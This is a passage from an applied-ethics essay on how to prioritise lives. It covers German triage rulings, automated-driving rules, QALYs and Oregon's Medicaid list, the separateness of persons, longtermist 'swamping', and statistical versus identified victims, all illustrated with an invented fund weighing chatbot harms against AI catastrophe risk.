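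This distinction is not always clear, because a disability can also lower the chance of surviving the acute illness. Some German lawyers had asked whether any criterion based on the chance of success discriminates against people in poor health, so that only a random draw would treat patients equally. The Court did not go that far, and let doctors consider other illnesses that make intensive care less likely to work. It worried more about mistakes. Experts had told it that medical staff often misjudge disabled people's quality of life, and the Court saw a risk that a frailty scale designed for other purposes would rate people as frailer because they need help with daily tasks.

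### Why the triage statute fell

Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. According to Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), the section made the current, short-term probability of survival the only criterion and required doctors to disregard disability, age and frailty. Two experienced doctors normally had to agree on each decision. The section also banned ex-post triage, which means taking a ventilator or bed away from a patient to give it to someone with better prospects.

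Fourteen doctors, supported by the doctors' union Marburger Bund, challenged the statute, and the Court struck it down in an order dated September 23, 2025. The official notice in the Bundesgesetzblatt, *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), declares section 5c void as incompatible with Article 12(1) of the Basic Law, which protects the freedom to practice an occupation. According to the Library of Congress, the Court held that this freedom covers a doctor's choice of treatment and that only a valid law can restrict it. Section 5c was not valid because the power to regulate triage belongs to the states. Two of the eight judges dissented.

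The Court did not examine the content of the triage rules in its 2025 order, so the order is not a ruling that the criteria were wrong or that doctors may rank patients however they like. It rejected the doctors' separate claim about freedom of conscience because they had not pointed to specific treatment decisions. The duty to protect disabled patients, which the Court announced in 2021, still stands.

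A critic on Verfassungsblog (2025), a website about constitutional law, complained that the Court had first blamed "the legislator" for failing to act and then, four years later, ruled that parliament was not the legislator responsible. In June 2026 the state health ministers agreed, with no votes against, that Germany needs a statute on triage. They also ordered a legal opinion on whether the states can pass one or the federal parliament must (Gesundheitsministerkonferenz, *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift*, 2026). Disabled patients have had a constitutional right to protection since 2021, but parliament took a year to provide that protection and the Court later removed it.

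In April 2026, the German Disability Council (Deutscher Behindertenrat), an alliance of disability organizations, set out what it wants from a new law. Its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts (BVerfG)* accepts short-term survival as the sole criterion, but only as a threshold. If several patients have a real chance of surviving with intensive care, doctors would not be allowed to compare their chances. In the ventilator example, the patient with a 40% chance would have the same claim as the patient with an 80% chance.

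If the estimates are accurate and doctors choose at random, the council's rule leads to about 20 more deaths in every hundred pairs. The council accepts this loss because it believes comparisons are especially likely to let discrimination in. If doctors habitually underestimate disabled patients' chances of survival, some of those 40% figures should be 80%, and in those cases ranking the patients saves no additional lives. The number of lives lost under the rule therefore depends on how well doctors can predict survival, which is a medical question that appeals to dignity can't settle.

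The council also wants to keep the ban on ex-post triage. The ban assures patients that nobody will switch off their ventilator to save someone else, but it also favors whoever falls ill first. An earlier Verfassungsblog post argued that the ban makes the other triage rules practically irrelevant, presumably because most beds in a crisis are already occupied. The ban is easier to defend if taking away a ventilator counts as killing, as in the airliner case, than if it counts as withdrawing an offer of help.

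### Cars that cannot avoid a crash

Automated cars may have to be programmed to choose between people before anyone knows who they will be. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), an expert panel appointed by the transport minister, published 20 rules for automated driving. If a crash is unavoidable, the car may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. iMOVE, an Australian transport research center, includes this rule in its summary. The commission also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but said that general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable.

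These two statements seem contradictory, because a car programmed to injure fewer people will sometimes hit one person instead of three. The commission argued that nobody knows who will be in the car's path when engineers write the software, and that a program that lowers everyone's risk is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it eventually injures. It compared this to vaccination, which protects people generally but harms a few whom nobody can identify beforehand.

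Suppose a car must hit either one person standing alone or three standing together, and each of the four is equally likely to be the one alone. If the car always steers towards the person alone, each has a 25% chance of being hit. If it picks a direction at random, each has a 50% chance. All four would sensibly choose the first program, and they wouldn't have to think that three lives are worth more than one to do so.

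The argument is weaker for anyone who knows in advance which position they will occupy. A cyclist who always rides alone gains less from such a program than people who walk in groups, and may even lose. The commission partly addressed this problem by adding that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice uninvolved people. Its members disagreed on some points, and they refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several in an emergency.

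An AI fund could use the same reasoning to defend saving the greatest expected number of lives. People who do not yet know whether a chatbot or a catastrophe threatens them more have reason to want the policy that most lowers their total risk. But the fund can't use this reasoning to defend a policy that lowers living people's risk less than the alternative would. In the invented example, the reasoning doesn't support the smallest catastrophe project, which would save an expected 80 living people, compared with 200 for the chatbot option.

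### How quality-adjusted life years work

In its 2021 order, the German court objected to ranking patients by how long they can expect to live, and feared that assumptions about quality of life would also count against disabled patients. Many health economists combine length and quality of life in a single measure, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A year in full health is one QALY, and a year in worse health counts for less, on a scale where being dead is 0.

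Economists usually get the weights from surveys. In one method, the time trade-off, they ask people how many years in full health would be just as good as ten years with a certain condition. If the average answer is six, a year with the condition has a weight of 0.6.

Suppose surveys give paralysis of the legs a weight of 0.6, and a health system is considering three treatments that each cost $120,000 per patient. The last column shows the results if the system values a year with paralysis as much as any other.

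| Treatment | QALYs with a weight of 0.6 | QALYs with a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Give a patient without a disability 20 more years of life | 20 | 20 |
| Give a paralyzed patient 20 more years of life | 12 | 20 |
| Cure the paralysis of a patient who will live for 20 years anyway | 8 | 0 |

At a weight of 0.6, saving the paralyzed patient costs $10,000 per QALY, compared with $6,000 for the other patient. A system that could afford to save only one would let the paralyzed patient die. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because the bad luck of being disabled also weakens a person's claim to rescue.

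Many disability advocates think the quality-adjusted life year would be demeaning even if no one were denied treatment because of it. The National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency, made this charge in the title of a 2019 report, *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability*. On this view, assigning life with paralysis a weight of 0.6 amounts to telling paralyzed people that their lives are worth three-fifths of other people's. The weights also often come from people without the disability, who tend to think it is worse than people who have it report.

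Economists reply that the weights describe states of health, not people. Someone who would give up four years of life to avoid paralysis is comparing two lives she might lead, and needn't think less of a paralyzed neighbor. Their best argument is the last row of the table. If a year with paralysis were worth exactly as much as a year without it, curing paralysis would have no value and a health system would have no reason to pay for it, which would hurt disabled people too.

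That reply justifies using the weights to compare treatments for the same person, but not to choose which person to save. The paralyzed patient may badly want a cure and still want to live for the next 20 years as much as anyone else does. Peter Singer and colleagues, including the economist Jeff Richardson, answered Harris with an argument much like the driving commission's. They argued that people who did not know whether they would be disabled would prefer a system that produced the most QALYs. But people who have been disabled from birth were never in that position, and they may reasonably ask why they should accept a bargain that other people would have made.

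A measure can also separate the two uses. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organization that assesses drug prices, reports one such measure alongside the QALY. It gives every added year of life the same weight for everyone but still counts improvements in quality during years the patient would have lived anyway. In the table, this would produce 20, 20 and 8, which seems to satisfy both sides, but it ignores quality in the added years. A drug that saved a patient's life and left her paralyzed would score as well as one that saved her life and let her walk.

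### Oregon's list

Oregon tried to apply such a ranking to a whole public program. Medicaid, the joint federal and state insurance program for people with low incomes, left out many of the state's poor. In 1989 Oregon decided to cover everyone below the poverty line and pay for it by covering fewer treatments. A commission would rank pairs of conditions and treatments by priority, and the legislature would fund the list from the top down until the money ran out.

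The commission's first list, in 1990, ranked treatments by their cost per unit of benefit. The physician David Hadorn described the result in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991). Capping a tooth cost about $38 and brought a small benefit for four years, while surgery for an ectopic pregnancy cost about $4,000 and usually saved the woman's life. Both cost just under $120 per unit of benefit, and the tooth cap ranked one place higher. The commission withdrew the list. For the next version, it first sorted treatments into broad categories, with life-saving ones near the top, and moved many items by hand. The legislature agreed to fund the first 587 of the 709 entries.

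Oregon needed federal permission to change its Medicaid program. In August 1992 Louis Sullivan, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, refused it, saying the plan conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. The commission had asked about a thousand residents by telephone to rate how bad various symptoms and limitations would be. Sullivan's department concluded that the ranking was based in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than another person's.

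The state replied that it had ranked treatments, not patients, and that the ratings had little influence on the final order. If the state was right about their influence, removing them would change few people's treatment, and the department's complaint was mostly about what the ratings implied. The complaint also had a practical basis, since a treatment that kept someone alive with a disability could rank below one that restored full health. Oregon removed the survey ratings, and the Clinton administration approved a revised plan in March 1993. The state went on ranking treatments and refusing to pay for those at the bottom, so the federal government had objected to the use of the ratings rather than to ranking itself.

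Congress has since taken a similar position. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the federal program for older and disabled people, from deciding what it covers by using a cost-per-QALY threshold or any similar measure that discounts the value of a life because of disability. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate some drug prices but forbids it to use research in a way that treats extending an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person's life as less valuable.

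In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a broader rule for organizations that it funds, including most hospitals and every state Medicaid program. They may not deny people care, or reduce their chance of getting it, by using a measure that places less value on extending the lives of disabled people. The rule does not ban QALYs by name, and researchers may still use them. Like the German court, the department objects to treating some people's survival as worth less but allows other ways of setting priorities.

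The invented fund's calculation would pass this test, because it counts each life as one. It would have trouble passing if the fund adjusted for quality of life, which it might easily do when comparing deaths with lesser harms. If the fund gave people with severe depression a weight of 0.5, preventing a severely depressed chatbot user's suicide would count for half as much as saving someone else with the same life expectancy. The user's family could then make the same complaint that Sullivan made against Oregon.

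### Reasons the public can check

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin doubted that people would ever agree on a principle for rationing care. In the 1997 article *Limits to Health Care* and the book *Setting Limits Fairly* (2002), they proposed instead that insurers and health agencies follow a fair procedure, which they called accountability for reasonableness. An organization that limits care must publish its decisions and its reasons. The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting everyone's needs with limited resources. Patients and doctors must be able to challenge a decision and have it revised in light of new evidence or arguments, and someone must enforce these requirements.

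The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to pay for, drew on this framework in its published principles. NICE uses QALYs, publishes the evidence and reasoning behind its recommendations, and allows manufacturers, professional bodies and patient groups to appeal. Appeal panels have sent recommendations back to the committees that made them, but individual patients cannot appeal to NICE against its general advice.

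Researchers have also tried the framework in poorer health systems. In 2011, Stephen Maluka and colleagues published an evaluation of its introduction in a district of Tanzania. Local health managers welcomed it and began to consult more widely and explain their priorities, but tight budgets, late payments from the central government and low public awareness limited what they could change. Studies like this are decent evidence that officials can follow the procedure, but they provide much less evidence about whether patients who lose out feel more respected, which is what an expressive objector would want to know.

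The procedure does address some insults. A board that must publish reasons relevant to everyone's needs can't dismiss chatbot deaths as negligible. The bereaved would learn why the money went elsewhere instead of having to guess at the board's attitude. A right to appeal goes further than an explanation because it treats them as people whose arguments could change the result, but only if an appeal can succeed. If a fund hears every family and never alters a grant, the appeals only delay its final decision.

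Publishing a demeaning reason doesn't make it less demeaning, though. Oregon's commission held public hearings and community meetings across the state and published its rankings. It was probably the most open attempt at rationing that any American government had made, and the openness helped disability advocates find the ratings they objected to. The relevance condition wouldn't have settled the matter either, because the commissioners and the advocates could both claim to be fair-minded while disagreeing about whether quality of life was a relevant reason. Oregon removed the ratings because federal officials had the power to refuse permission and could base the refusal on a law against discrimination.

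## Whether expected value treats people as interchangeable

The invented fund counts every life as one, so it avoids the complaint that disability advocates made against Oregon. But this invites the complaint that a board looking only at which number is larger doesn't seem to care who the people are. It would then be treating them as interchangeable, as if one person could replace another with nothing lost.

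### Four claims in one word

People who use the word "interchangeable" may mean any of four claims, and ranking by expected value does not require accepting all of them.

| Claim | Applied to the invented fund | Does expected-value triage need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Saving one chatbot user is as good as saving one victim of the catastrophe | Yes |
| Addition | Saving 800 people is four times as good as saving 200 | Yes |
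| Outweighing | The expected gain to the 800 justifies leaving the 200 unprotected | Yes |
| Replacement | Saving the 800 makes up for the 200 deaths, so there is nothing to regret | No |

The board needs comparison to rank anything, addition to use the number of people, and outweighing to let a gain to some people justify a loss to others. But it can do all of this without believing that one person can replace another. A parent with two sick children and one dose of medicine may give it to the child who is more likely to recover, and nobody would infer that the surviving child makes up for the other.

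Some philosophers are uneasy about even comparing the value of lives. If two lives were exactly equal in value and a rescuer could save only one, adding a dollar to one side would settle whom to save, which seems odd. Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, allows that lives may be only roughly equal in value, but sees nothing disrespectful in comparing them exactly. Someone can be so evenly torn between two irreplaceable things that the slightest inducement decides the choice.

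C. S. Lewis made a bolder objection to adding up different people's suffering. He pointed out in 1940 that when two people have equally bad toothaches, nobody has a toothache twice as bad, and concluded that the world can never contain more suffering than the most that one person can suffer. Steuwer, in *One by one*, a thesis on what morality owes to separate persons, thinks this goes too far, since it would make a famine no worse than the death of the victim who suffered most.

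### Rawls and Nozick on separate persons

The best-known objection to outweighing is that it ignores the separateness of persons. The objection starts from how people make decisions about their own lives. For example, going to the dentist is sensible because the discomfort spares the same person worse pain later. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* explains that utilitarianism extends this reasoning by balancing harms to some people against benefits to others.

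In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined an impartial spectator who enters into everyone's position and cancels losses against gains as if they all fell within a single life. He objected that this merges many people into one, and concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons."

Robert Nozick put the point more sharply in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that there are only individuals, each with one life, and no social being that makes sacrifices for its own later good. A person whom others sacrifice "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice".

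Nozick was writing about using people, and a fund that passes over chatbot users does not use them. His argument applies better to a company that releases a faulty product to learn from its failures. Each of the 800 also has only one life. Critics have doubted that Nozick's point can be a general rule, because if it ruled out every uncompensated loss, nobody would have to accept even a small loss to help a stranger.

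Steuwer finds two separate demands in Rawls's objection. Arguments for a moral principle should not treat many people as one person, and the principle itself should not permit certain trade-offs, whatever the argument for it. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick accepted that the distinction between persons is fundamental, but denied that his theory depended on extending one person's prudence to everyone. The invented fund could take the same position. It would fail the first demand if it compared humanity to a patient at the dentist, but not if it argued that each of the 800 has a claim to protection.

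One defense of triage is that people would choose it if they didn't know whom it would help. The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected that this reasoning treats the lives of different people as possible lives of one chooser. A bad outcome that never happens doesn't harm the chooser, but under a real policy somebody has to live through it. The objection is weaker when people actually face the risk beforehand, as road users do, than when they have to imagine not knowing their position, as someone disabled from birth would.

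### Banknotes and drowning strangers

Someone who swaps a $20 bill for two tens has lost nothing, because the only point of having the bill was to have $20. Someone who spends $5 to get $10 back has nothing to regret either. It would have been nicer to get the $10 for free, but the $5 did not matter for its own sake.

Suppose a rescuer can reach only one of two drowning strangers, and their prospects are the same. She saves one and the other drowns. She has done nothing wrong, and just as many people would have survived if she had saved the other. Yet if she felt as indifferent as she would between a $20 bill and two tens, most people would think something was badly wrong with her.

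In a similar case from Chappell, Connie has enough antivenom to save one of two poison victims and feels completely indifferent about which. Chappell agrees with critics of utilitarianism that her indifference is a deep moral mistake, and traces it to her only ultimate desire, which is to maximize total welfare. She values each victim's welfare only as a means to that total, as someone might value each banknote only as a means to being rich.

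Chappell argues that utilitarians need not think like Connie. They can hold that each person's welfare is a separate final value, meaning something that matters for its own sake. A rescuer who accepts this wants the first stranger to survive and separately wants the second to survive. If she can save only one, she is torn, and afterwards she has reason to regret the other's death for that person's sake. If she saves five people and lets one drown, the gain to the five outweighs that person's loss but does not cancel it.

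The drowning case supports Chappell's distinction. The banknotes are equal in value, and so are the strangers, but only choosing between the strangers leaves the chooser with a loss. Someone can therefore accept that the value of people's lives can be compared, added and outweighed, and still deny that one person can replace another.

The fund's board can't feel torn between people it has never heard of, and it couldn't name any of the 800. Chappell thinks general concern for unknown people can stand in for concern about each of them, provided the board would care about them individually if it knew who they were. That seems right, since the alternative is to care only about people one has met.

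Chappell's later essay *Separate people have independent value* (2025) turns the argument against people who refuse to add up harms to different people. In its example, Amy wants each person to flourish, so she is more upset the more people suffer. Jim wants only that the worst-off person be less badly off, so he stops caring about anyone's suffering once he finds somebody worse off. Chappell argues that Amy respects people's separate value better than Jim.

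She surely does, but few opponents of simple addition are like Jim. Steuwer, for example, lets many weaker claims outweigh a stronger one if they are serious enough to be relevant. Chappell's argument is most persuasive when everyone stands to lose the same thing, which is roughly the fund's situation if one looks only at who might die.

### Regret that never changes the ranking

Chappell's regretful utilitarian and the indifferent Connie can make the same decisions. Seth Lazar, in *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options*, thinks this shows that Chappell has misunderstood the objection, which concerns what people ought to do and not how they feel about it. Lazar holds that a person's well-being matters, but that the person also matters unconditionally, over and above that well-being. On his view, if anyone may impose a loss of X on one person whenever somebody else gains X + 1, the loser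 is only "a cell in a spreadsheet", even if the person who imposes the loss regrets it.

Lazar imagines a park manager who must cull some kangaroos so that the others do not starve. It would be callous not to regret the deaths, but Lazar thinks the manager may trade kangaroos' lives against one another in a way that nobody may trade people's. If regret is fitting in both cases, it can't be what makes people special. Chappell (2018) replies in *Acts, Attitudes, and the Separateness of Persons* that regretting the deaths already means treating kangaroos as separate individuals. Critics still have to explain why valuing people separately should limit what anyone may do for the greater good.

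Steuwer explains this by comparing people with paintings. It might be right to sacrifice one Monet to save five equally great Magrittes, though a curator would still regret losing the Monet. But a person who loses an arm, unlike a painting, suffers the loss, can demand that others justify letting it happen, and may be owed something by them. On this view, people must show respect for separate persons in what they do for one another as well as in how they feel.

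This explains why the board owes the 200 an answer, but not which answer to give, because the 800 can demand a justification too. Lazar's limits don't settle the matter either. They restrict harming some people to benefit others and let people put their own interests first within reason, but a fund choosing between two groups of strangers does neither. Lazar also accepts that other people's well-being can require us to act. So even this critic's view gives the fund considerable latitude to save the larger number.

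Lazar concedes that a utilitarian would reject the account of moral status behind these limits. Fischer, in *Consequentialism and the separateness of persons*, similarly complains that existing versions of the objection are too easy to answer, because they target parts of the theory that its defenders can amend. Chappell's reply is an example, since it amends the theory of value without changing any decision.

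The board's regret is a good answer to the strict reading of the expressive objection, which concerns the board's attitude, because a board that regrets what it can't do for the 200 does not hold them in contempt. A dignitary objector who thinks nobody should decide by comparing 800 with 200 would still object, since the board still decides that way.

Regret is also easy to profess, and a bereaved family might suspect that the board's regret is no more real than the neglectful father's love in Anderson and Pildes's example. How the board reports its decision would be some evidence of whether it is. Suppose the catastrophe project saved exactly 800 people. A board that announced "600 lives saved on net" would treat the 200 deaths as cancelled out by the lives saved, like the $5 that bought $10. A board that reported 800 people saved and 200 people it failed to protect would use the same figures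 but acknowledge every death.

In reality, the board would almost certainly have no survivors to report. The 200 would have died because a chance of saving others outweighed their deaths, and no one else would have lived as a result. That doesn't make the decision wrong, but it gives the board more to regret.

### People who might never exist

Regret has to be about someone. The stranger who drowned was a particular person, and so are the users whom chatbots will kill. But if the hypothetical catastrophe happens, the trillion people whose lives it prevents will never have existed. Chappell calls merely possible people "the toughest case".

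Including AI victims in expected value rankings revives an old suspicion that utilitarians treat people as containers of value. In 1906 the utilitarian James MacKaye compared sentient beings, which turn resources into happiness, to boilers, which turn coal into steam. The philosopher Tom Regan later compared them to cups holding a sweet liquid. If only the liquid matters, breaking a cup is no loss as long as someone has first poured its contents into another.

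For people who already exist, Chappell has a plausible reply. Happiness is good because it is good for the person who has it. Death also cuts short that person's plans, so creating a slightly happier substitute would not make up for killing someone. But in the fund's estimate for the one-in-ten-million cut in risk, 100,000 of the 100,800 expected lives belong to people not yet born. If the board fails, none of those 100,000 lives will have been cut short. The board seems to want these people to exist because they would add happiness to the world.

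Defenders can answer that if the board succeeds, the people it makes possible will be as real as anyone, with plans of their own and lives that are good for them. That is a good answer to the charge that the board cares about happiness and not about the people who will enjoy it, but it doesn't show that anyone loses if those people never exist.

Chappell admits that the board's general concern can't stand in for concern about each possible person, because those people may never exist. Chappell instead suggests wanting each possible life separately. Someone might want Bill to have a happy child and also want Max to have one, and feel torn if only one of them could. A critic could reply that this is really concern for Bill and Max. Indifference may seem the only sensible response to whether the hundredth child born in 2500 is a boy or a girl. Chappell is unsure about this, and adds that if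 possible people really are interchangeable, every moral theory will have to accommodate that.

That last reply is too quick. If a theory gives no weight to creating happy people, treating possible people as interchangeable doesn't disadvantage the living. It is a problem only for a theory that counts possible lives as gains and weighs them against the deaths of existing people.

Chappell's account of regret also makes the two groups look different. Chappell says in a footnote that if we pass up the chance to bring a different person into existence, there is no one for whose sake to regret the choice. The board would therefore have reason to regret passing over the 200 chatbot users for the sake of each of them, but if it passed over the 100,000, it might regret that the world was emptier without regretting it for anyone's sake. Chappell leaves open whether existing people should therefore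 come first, and says only that respect for separate persons does not require it.

### Bostrom's "mere ripples"

In his 2026 paper on superintelligence, Nick Bostrom considered only the interests of living people. He had taken a much longer view in an early paper on human extinction. *Existential Risks* (2002) lists disasters that include both world wars, the Black Death, AIDS and the chemical leak at Bhopal. "Tragic as such events are to the people immediately affected", Bostrom writes, from the perspective of humankind even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life."

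Bostrom was explaining why people are bad at dealing with threats to the whole species. They learned to manage wars and epidemics by trial and error, which doesn't work for a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. About a page earlier, he had said that calling a catastrophe survivable does not mean it is acceptable or not very serious, and that a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years would be extremely horrible. Quoting the ripples without these remarks makes him sound more callous than he was.

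He gave two reasons for the comparison: the disasters had not decided the long-term fate of humanity, and they had not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness. The first is a historical claim that a survivor of Bhopal could agree with. The second is harder to hear because it measures a disaster against everyone's happiness combined, and by that standard almost any atrocity is small if the population is large enough.

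A defender who follows Chappell can say that the total barely changed and that each death was still a complete loss, since the total matters only because of the people in it. This is consistent, but it does not fit Bostrom's metaphor well. A ripple leaves the sea as it was, while on Chappell's view nothing later makes up for a death. Bostrom's reasons were respectable and his caveats seem sincere, but the metaphor still suggests that people can be replaced, an idea his argument does not need.

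### Equal weight without influence

Swamping occurs when present people count as much as everyone else in a decision, but are so outnumbered that their interests never affect the result. Riedener's *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* illustrates this with the American government's choice between helping Ukraine resist Russia's invasion and reducing the risk that AI escapes human control. If the very long-term effects of each option decide the matter, the 43 million Ukrainians are "practically irrelevant". Aiding them could still be the better option, but only because of its effects on later ages, such as deterring future wars.

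Riedener supposes that a septillion people (10²⁴) could live in the future. A one-in-a-billion chance of affecting them all affects a quadrillion people in expectation. Even if all Ukrainians' lives depended on the government's aid, and it counted each of them ten million times over, the total would be 430 trillion, less than half a quadrillion. Riedener infers that no fixed extra weight for living people can solve the problem, because a large enough estimate of the future population would always overcome it. He thinks the living must sometimes take priority however many future people are at stake.

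His reasons are that people cannot properly appreciate what will make lives good a million years from now, and that a life spent serving such distant goods would lack authenticity and meaning. These reasons are not about insult or dignity, and they depend on disputed assumptions about well-being and about how strange the future will be. He also thinks that governments should do much more for the far future than they do. No government was neglecting the present for the sake of the future. By the figures he cites, American aid to Ukraine reached $68 billion within the first year of the war, while the whole world was spending at most $50 million a year on reducing existential risk from AI.

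Expected value does not by itself cause swamping. If the invented fund counts only living people, 200 and 800 are close enough that better evidence about chatbots could change the decision. If it also counts the trillion, the board would change its mind only if chatbots threatened more than 100,800 lives. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, present people have no influence. Even if $100 could do each of the 8 billion people now alive as much good as saving their life, without affecting later generations, it would achieve less than 1% of the estimated good from spending it on AI risk.

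In a 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill said that in a wide class of decisions one can often ignore effects in the first hundred or even thousand years, which "act as little more than tie-breakers". The 2021 version rests the case on choosing a career and spending money that is not tied to any cause, which they consider the most important decisions people face. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney add that the standard arguments do not establish that the far future settles nearly every choice, but leave open whether it does. The clearest case of swamping is thus a philanthropic fund with unrestricted money, rather than a company that owes its users a safe product.

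People can have equal weight and no influence without being insulted. In a national election, each vote counts the same and almost none changes the result, yet losing voters don't usually conclude that the state despises them. But they could have won if enough people had agreed with them, and they may win next time. People whose claims are swamped in an expected value calculation would lose even if they all agreed, and they would lose again whenever the same calculation came up.

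Hupfer, in *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, argues that repeated decisions can together cause serious harm even if no single one does. She imagines a law that does not mention a minority but steadily diverts resources to a better-off group nearby. After ten years the minority is much worse off and can reasonably claim that the law seriously harmed it. In the same way, always putting the far future first could add up to systematic neglect of people in need today, especially in poor countries. The comparison is strongest for governments, which owe their citizens a share of public resources. Strangers have no similar claim on a private fund, although they would have reason to worry if every fund set its priorities this way.

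Swamping also affects how a board deliberates. If no fact about present victims could change the outcome, the board has no reason to find out how many there are or what happened to them. It could invite bereaved parents to a hearing knowing that nothing they said could change its decision. Giving every life equal weight is a form of respect, but people who ask for respect usually also want a decision-maker to be open to what they have to say, and a swamped calculation gives the board no reason to be.

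The board could restore that openness by reserving part of its money for present harms. Suppose it set aside $10 million of the $100 million, and results were proportional to spending. The reserve would prevent 20 chatbot deaths, and the board could use evidence from families to help decide how to spend it. The board would also give up 10,080 expected lives, 80 of them among people alive today and 10,000 among people not yet born.

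## Identified people, statistical people and people not yet born

The $10 million reserve would prevent 20 deaths but do nothing for anyone a chatbot has already harmed. People who want to put present victims first often have two groups in mind. The first is people whom AI has harmed or is harming now, such as Porcha Woodruff after her wrongful arrest. The second is people whom a new safeguard would protect next year, though strictly speaking they are not present victims.

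### What each group can receive

A company can apologize to the people it has harmed, compensate them, pay for their care and find out what went wrong. Nobody knows who next year's victims will be, so the company can only lower their risk, which is also all anyone can do for the victims of a later catastrophe.

The complaint about recognition therefore belongs to identified people such as Woodruff, who has an injury that somebody ought to acknowledge. A user whom a safeguard saves next year will have no such injury, and will probably never learn that she was in danger.

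Most of the spending, however, serves the second group. The invented fund's chatbot option pays only for prevention. A critic who says that rejecting it tells bereaved families their children did not matter is therefore treating protection for strangers as a message to the families. Sometimes that is reasonable. Maria Raine has campaigned for guardrails on chatbots, and a board that brushed her request aside would be dismissing her as well as the safeguard. But the board could take the request seriously, refuse it and explain why, as legislatures do with many bills that victims support.

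An organization can serve one group and fail the other. A company might spend $100 million on safeguards and still owe the parents an answer because its lawyers return their letters unopened. Another might settle generously with the parents but leave the fault in place, so other people remain at risk.

Recognition costs less than prevention, but it still costs money. If investigating a death and supporting the family cost $100,000, doing so for 200 families would cost $20 million. Taking that money from the catastrophe option would save 160 fewer people alive today, in expectation. A charitable fund might reasonably hesitate to do that, but the company that made the chatbot has less excuse, since it owes the families a response and can pay for one out of its revenue.

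### The case for people nobody can name

Next year's chatbot victims are statistical people, meaning people who will be harmed or saved but whom nobody can yet name. Lisa Heinzerling, who with Frank Ackerman attacked the pricing of lives, argues that statistical people have the same right to protection as anyone else. *The Rights of Statistical People* (Heinzerling, 2000) opens with two cases. Nobody may shoot a stranger just because the killing is worth $10 million to them and officials value a life at less. Yet many analysts would let a factory keep emitting a deadly pollutant if stopping would cost more than the official value of the lives lost. Heinzerling thinks the word "statistical" makes the second case seem acceptable, and she looks for a difference between the cases that would justify it.

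Not knowing who the victims will be does not seem to be enough to weaken people's response. When somebody put cyanide in Tylenol capsules in 1982, nobody knew who would swallow the next one, yet the public response was no weaker for that and may have been stronger. City residents, by contrast, regularly meet homeless people who ask them for help, and give them little or nothing. After the 1999 earthquake in Turkey, rescuers came from across the world to dig for people they knew only by their cries. Heinzerling suspects that identifying *with* a victim affects people more than being able to identify one. If that is right, putting identified victims first will tend to favor people who resemble the helpers.

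Heinzerling chose these examples to make a point, and they have other explanations. A rescuer can pull someone out of the rubble, but a passer-by can't end someone's homelessness with a few dollars. *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) describes a real tendency, which psychologists have tested in experiments, to help people identified as being at high risk more readily than unidentified people who suffer similar harm. But this tendency doesn't undermine Heinzerling's moral argument, because a person's right not to be poisoned can't depend on whether the polluter knows her name.

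Uncertainty does not justify valuing lives less either. Heinzerling argues that if scientists doubt that a chemical kills people, they should lower their estimate of the probability, not the value of the lives. Expected-value triage does this by multiplying lives by the chance of saving them. Someone who accepts her argument may object to pricing lives, but has no reason to object to a fund that does this multiplication.

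The fund's two options involve different kinds of uncertainty. If chatbots would kill about 200 people in unconnected incidents, some people will almost certainly die, but no one knows who. A catastrophe that killed everyone would have identifiable victims among the living, but it might not happen. Heinzerling accuses analysts of pretending that statistical people do not really die. That claim would be false for chatbot users but most likely true for the 800 expected victims of the catastrophe, because the project has only a one-in-ten-million chance of making a difference. This low probability is no reason to value them less, since the estimate of 800 already includes it.

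In *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, the philosopher Caspar Hare (2012) asks whom a careless decision wrongs. He begins with wrongs that have a definite victim, such as feeding you contaminated meat, ignoring your SOS, stealing your things, or "brazenly discounting your opinions". The last is close to an expressive wrong. A grocer who puts one contaminated package among a thousand does not know who will buy it, but whoever eats the meat can say afterwards that the grocer wronged them.

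Victims are harder to identify when a company skips a safeguard. If 300 users die in a year and the safeguard would have reduced the number to 100, each of the 300 families may wonder whether their relative was one of the 200 it would have saved, with no way to find out. There may not even be a fact about which 200 would have lived, because the safeguard would have altered thousands of conversations in unpredictable ways. The company still wronged people, plausibly every user it needlessly put at risk. This fits Heinzerling's view that imposing a risk of death is an injury in itself, separate from the death.

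That answer gives unnamed users a claim against the company, and everyone else alive a similar claim against a developer who recklessly raises the risk of catastrophe. It gives neither group a claim against a fund that endangers nobody.

### The rule of rescue

The bioethicist Albert Jonsen coined the phrase "rule of rescue" in 1986 for people's sense that they must save identifiable individuals from avoidable death, even when the money could do more good elsewhere. *On the Human Right to Health* notes that health ministries face this conflict all the time, for example when a sympathetic child comes forward and demands an expensive treatment.

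John McKie and Jeff Richardson defended the rule in 2003, partly on expressive grounds. They argued that rescues increase well-being by reinforcing people's belief that they live in a community that values life highly. They also saw a fairness problem, because being identifiable does not seem a morally relevant reason for saving one person instead of another.

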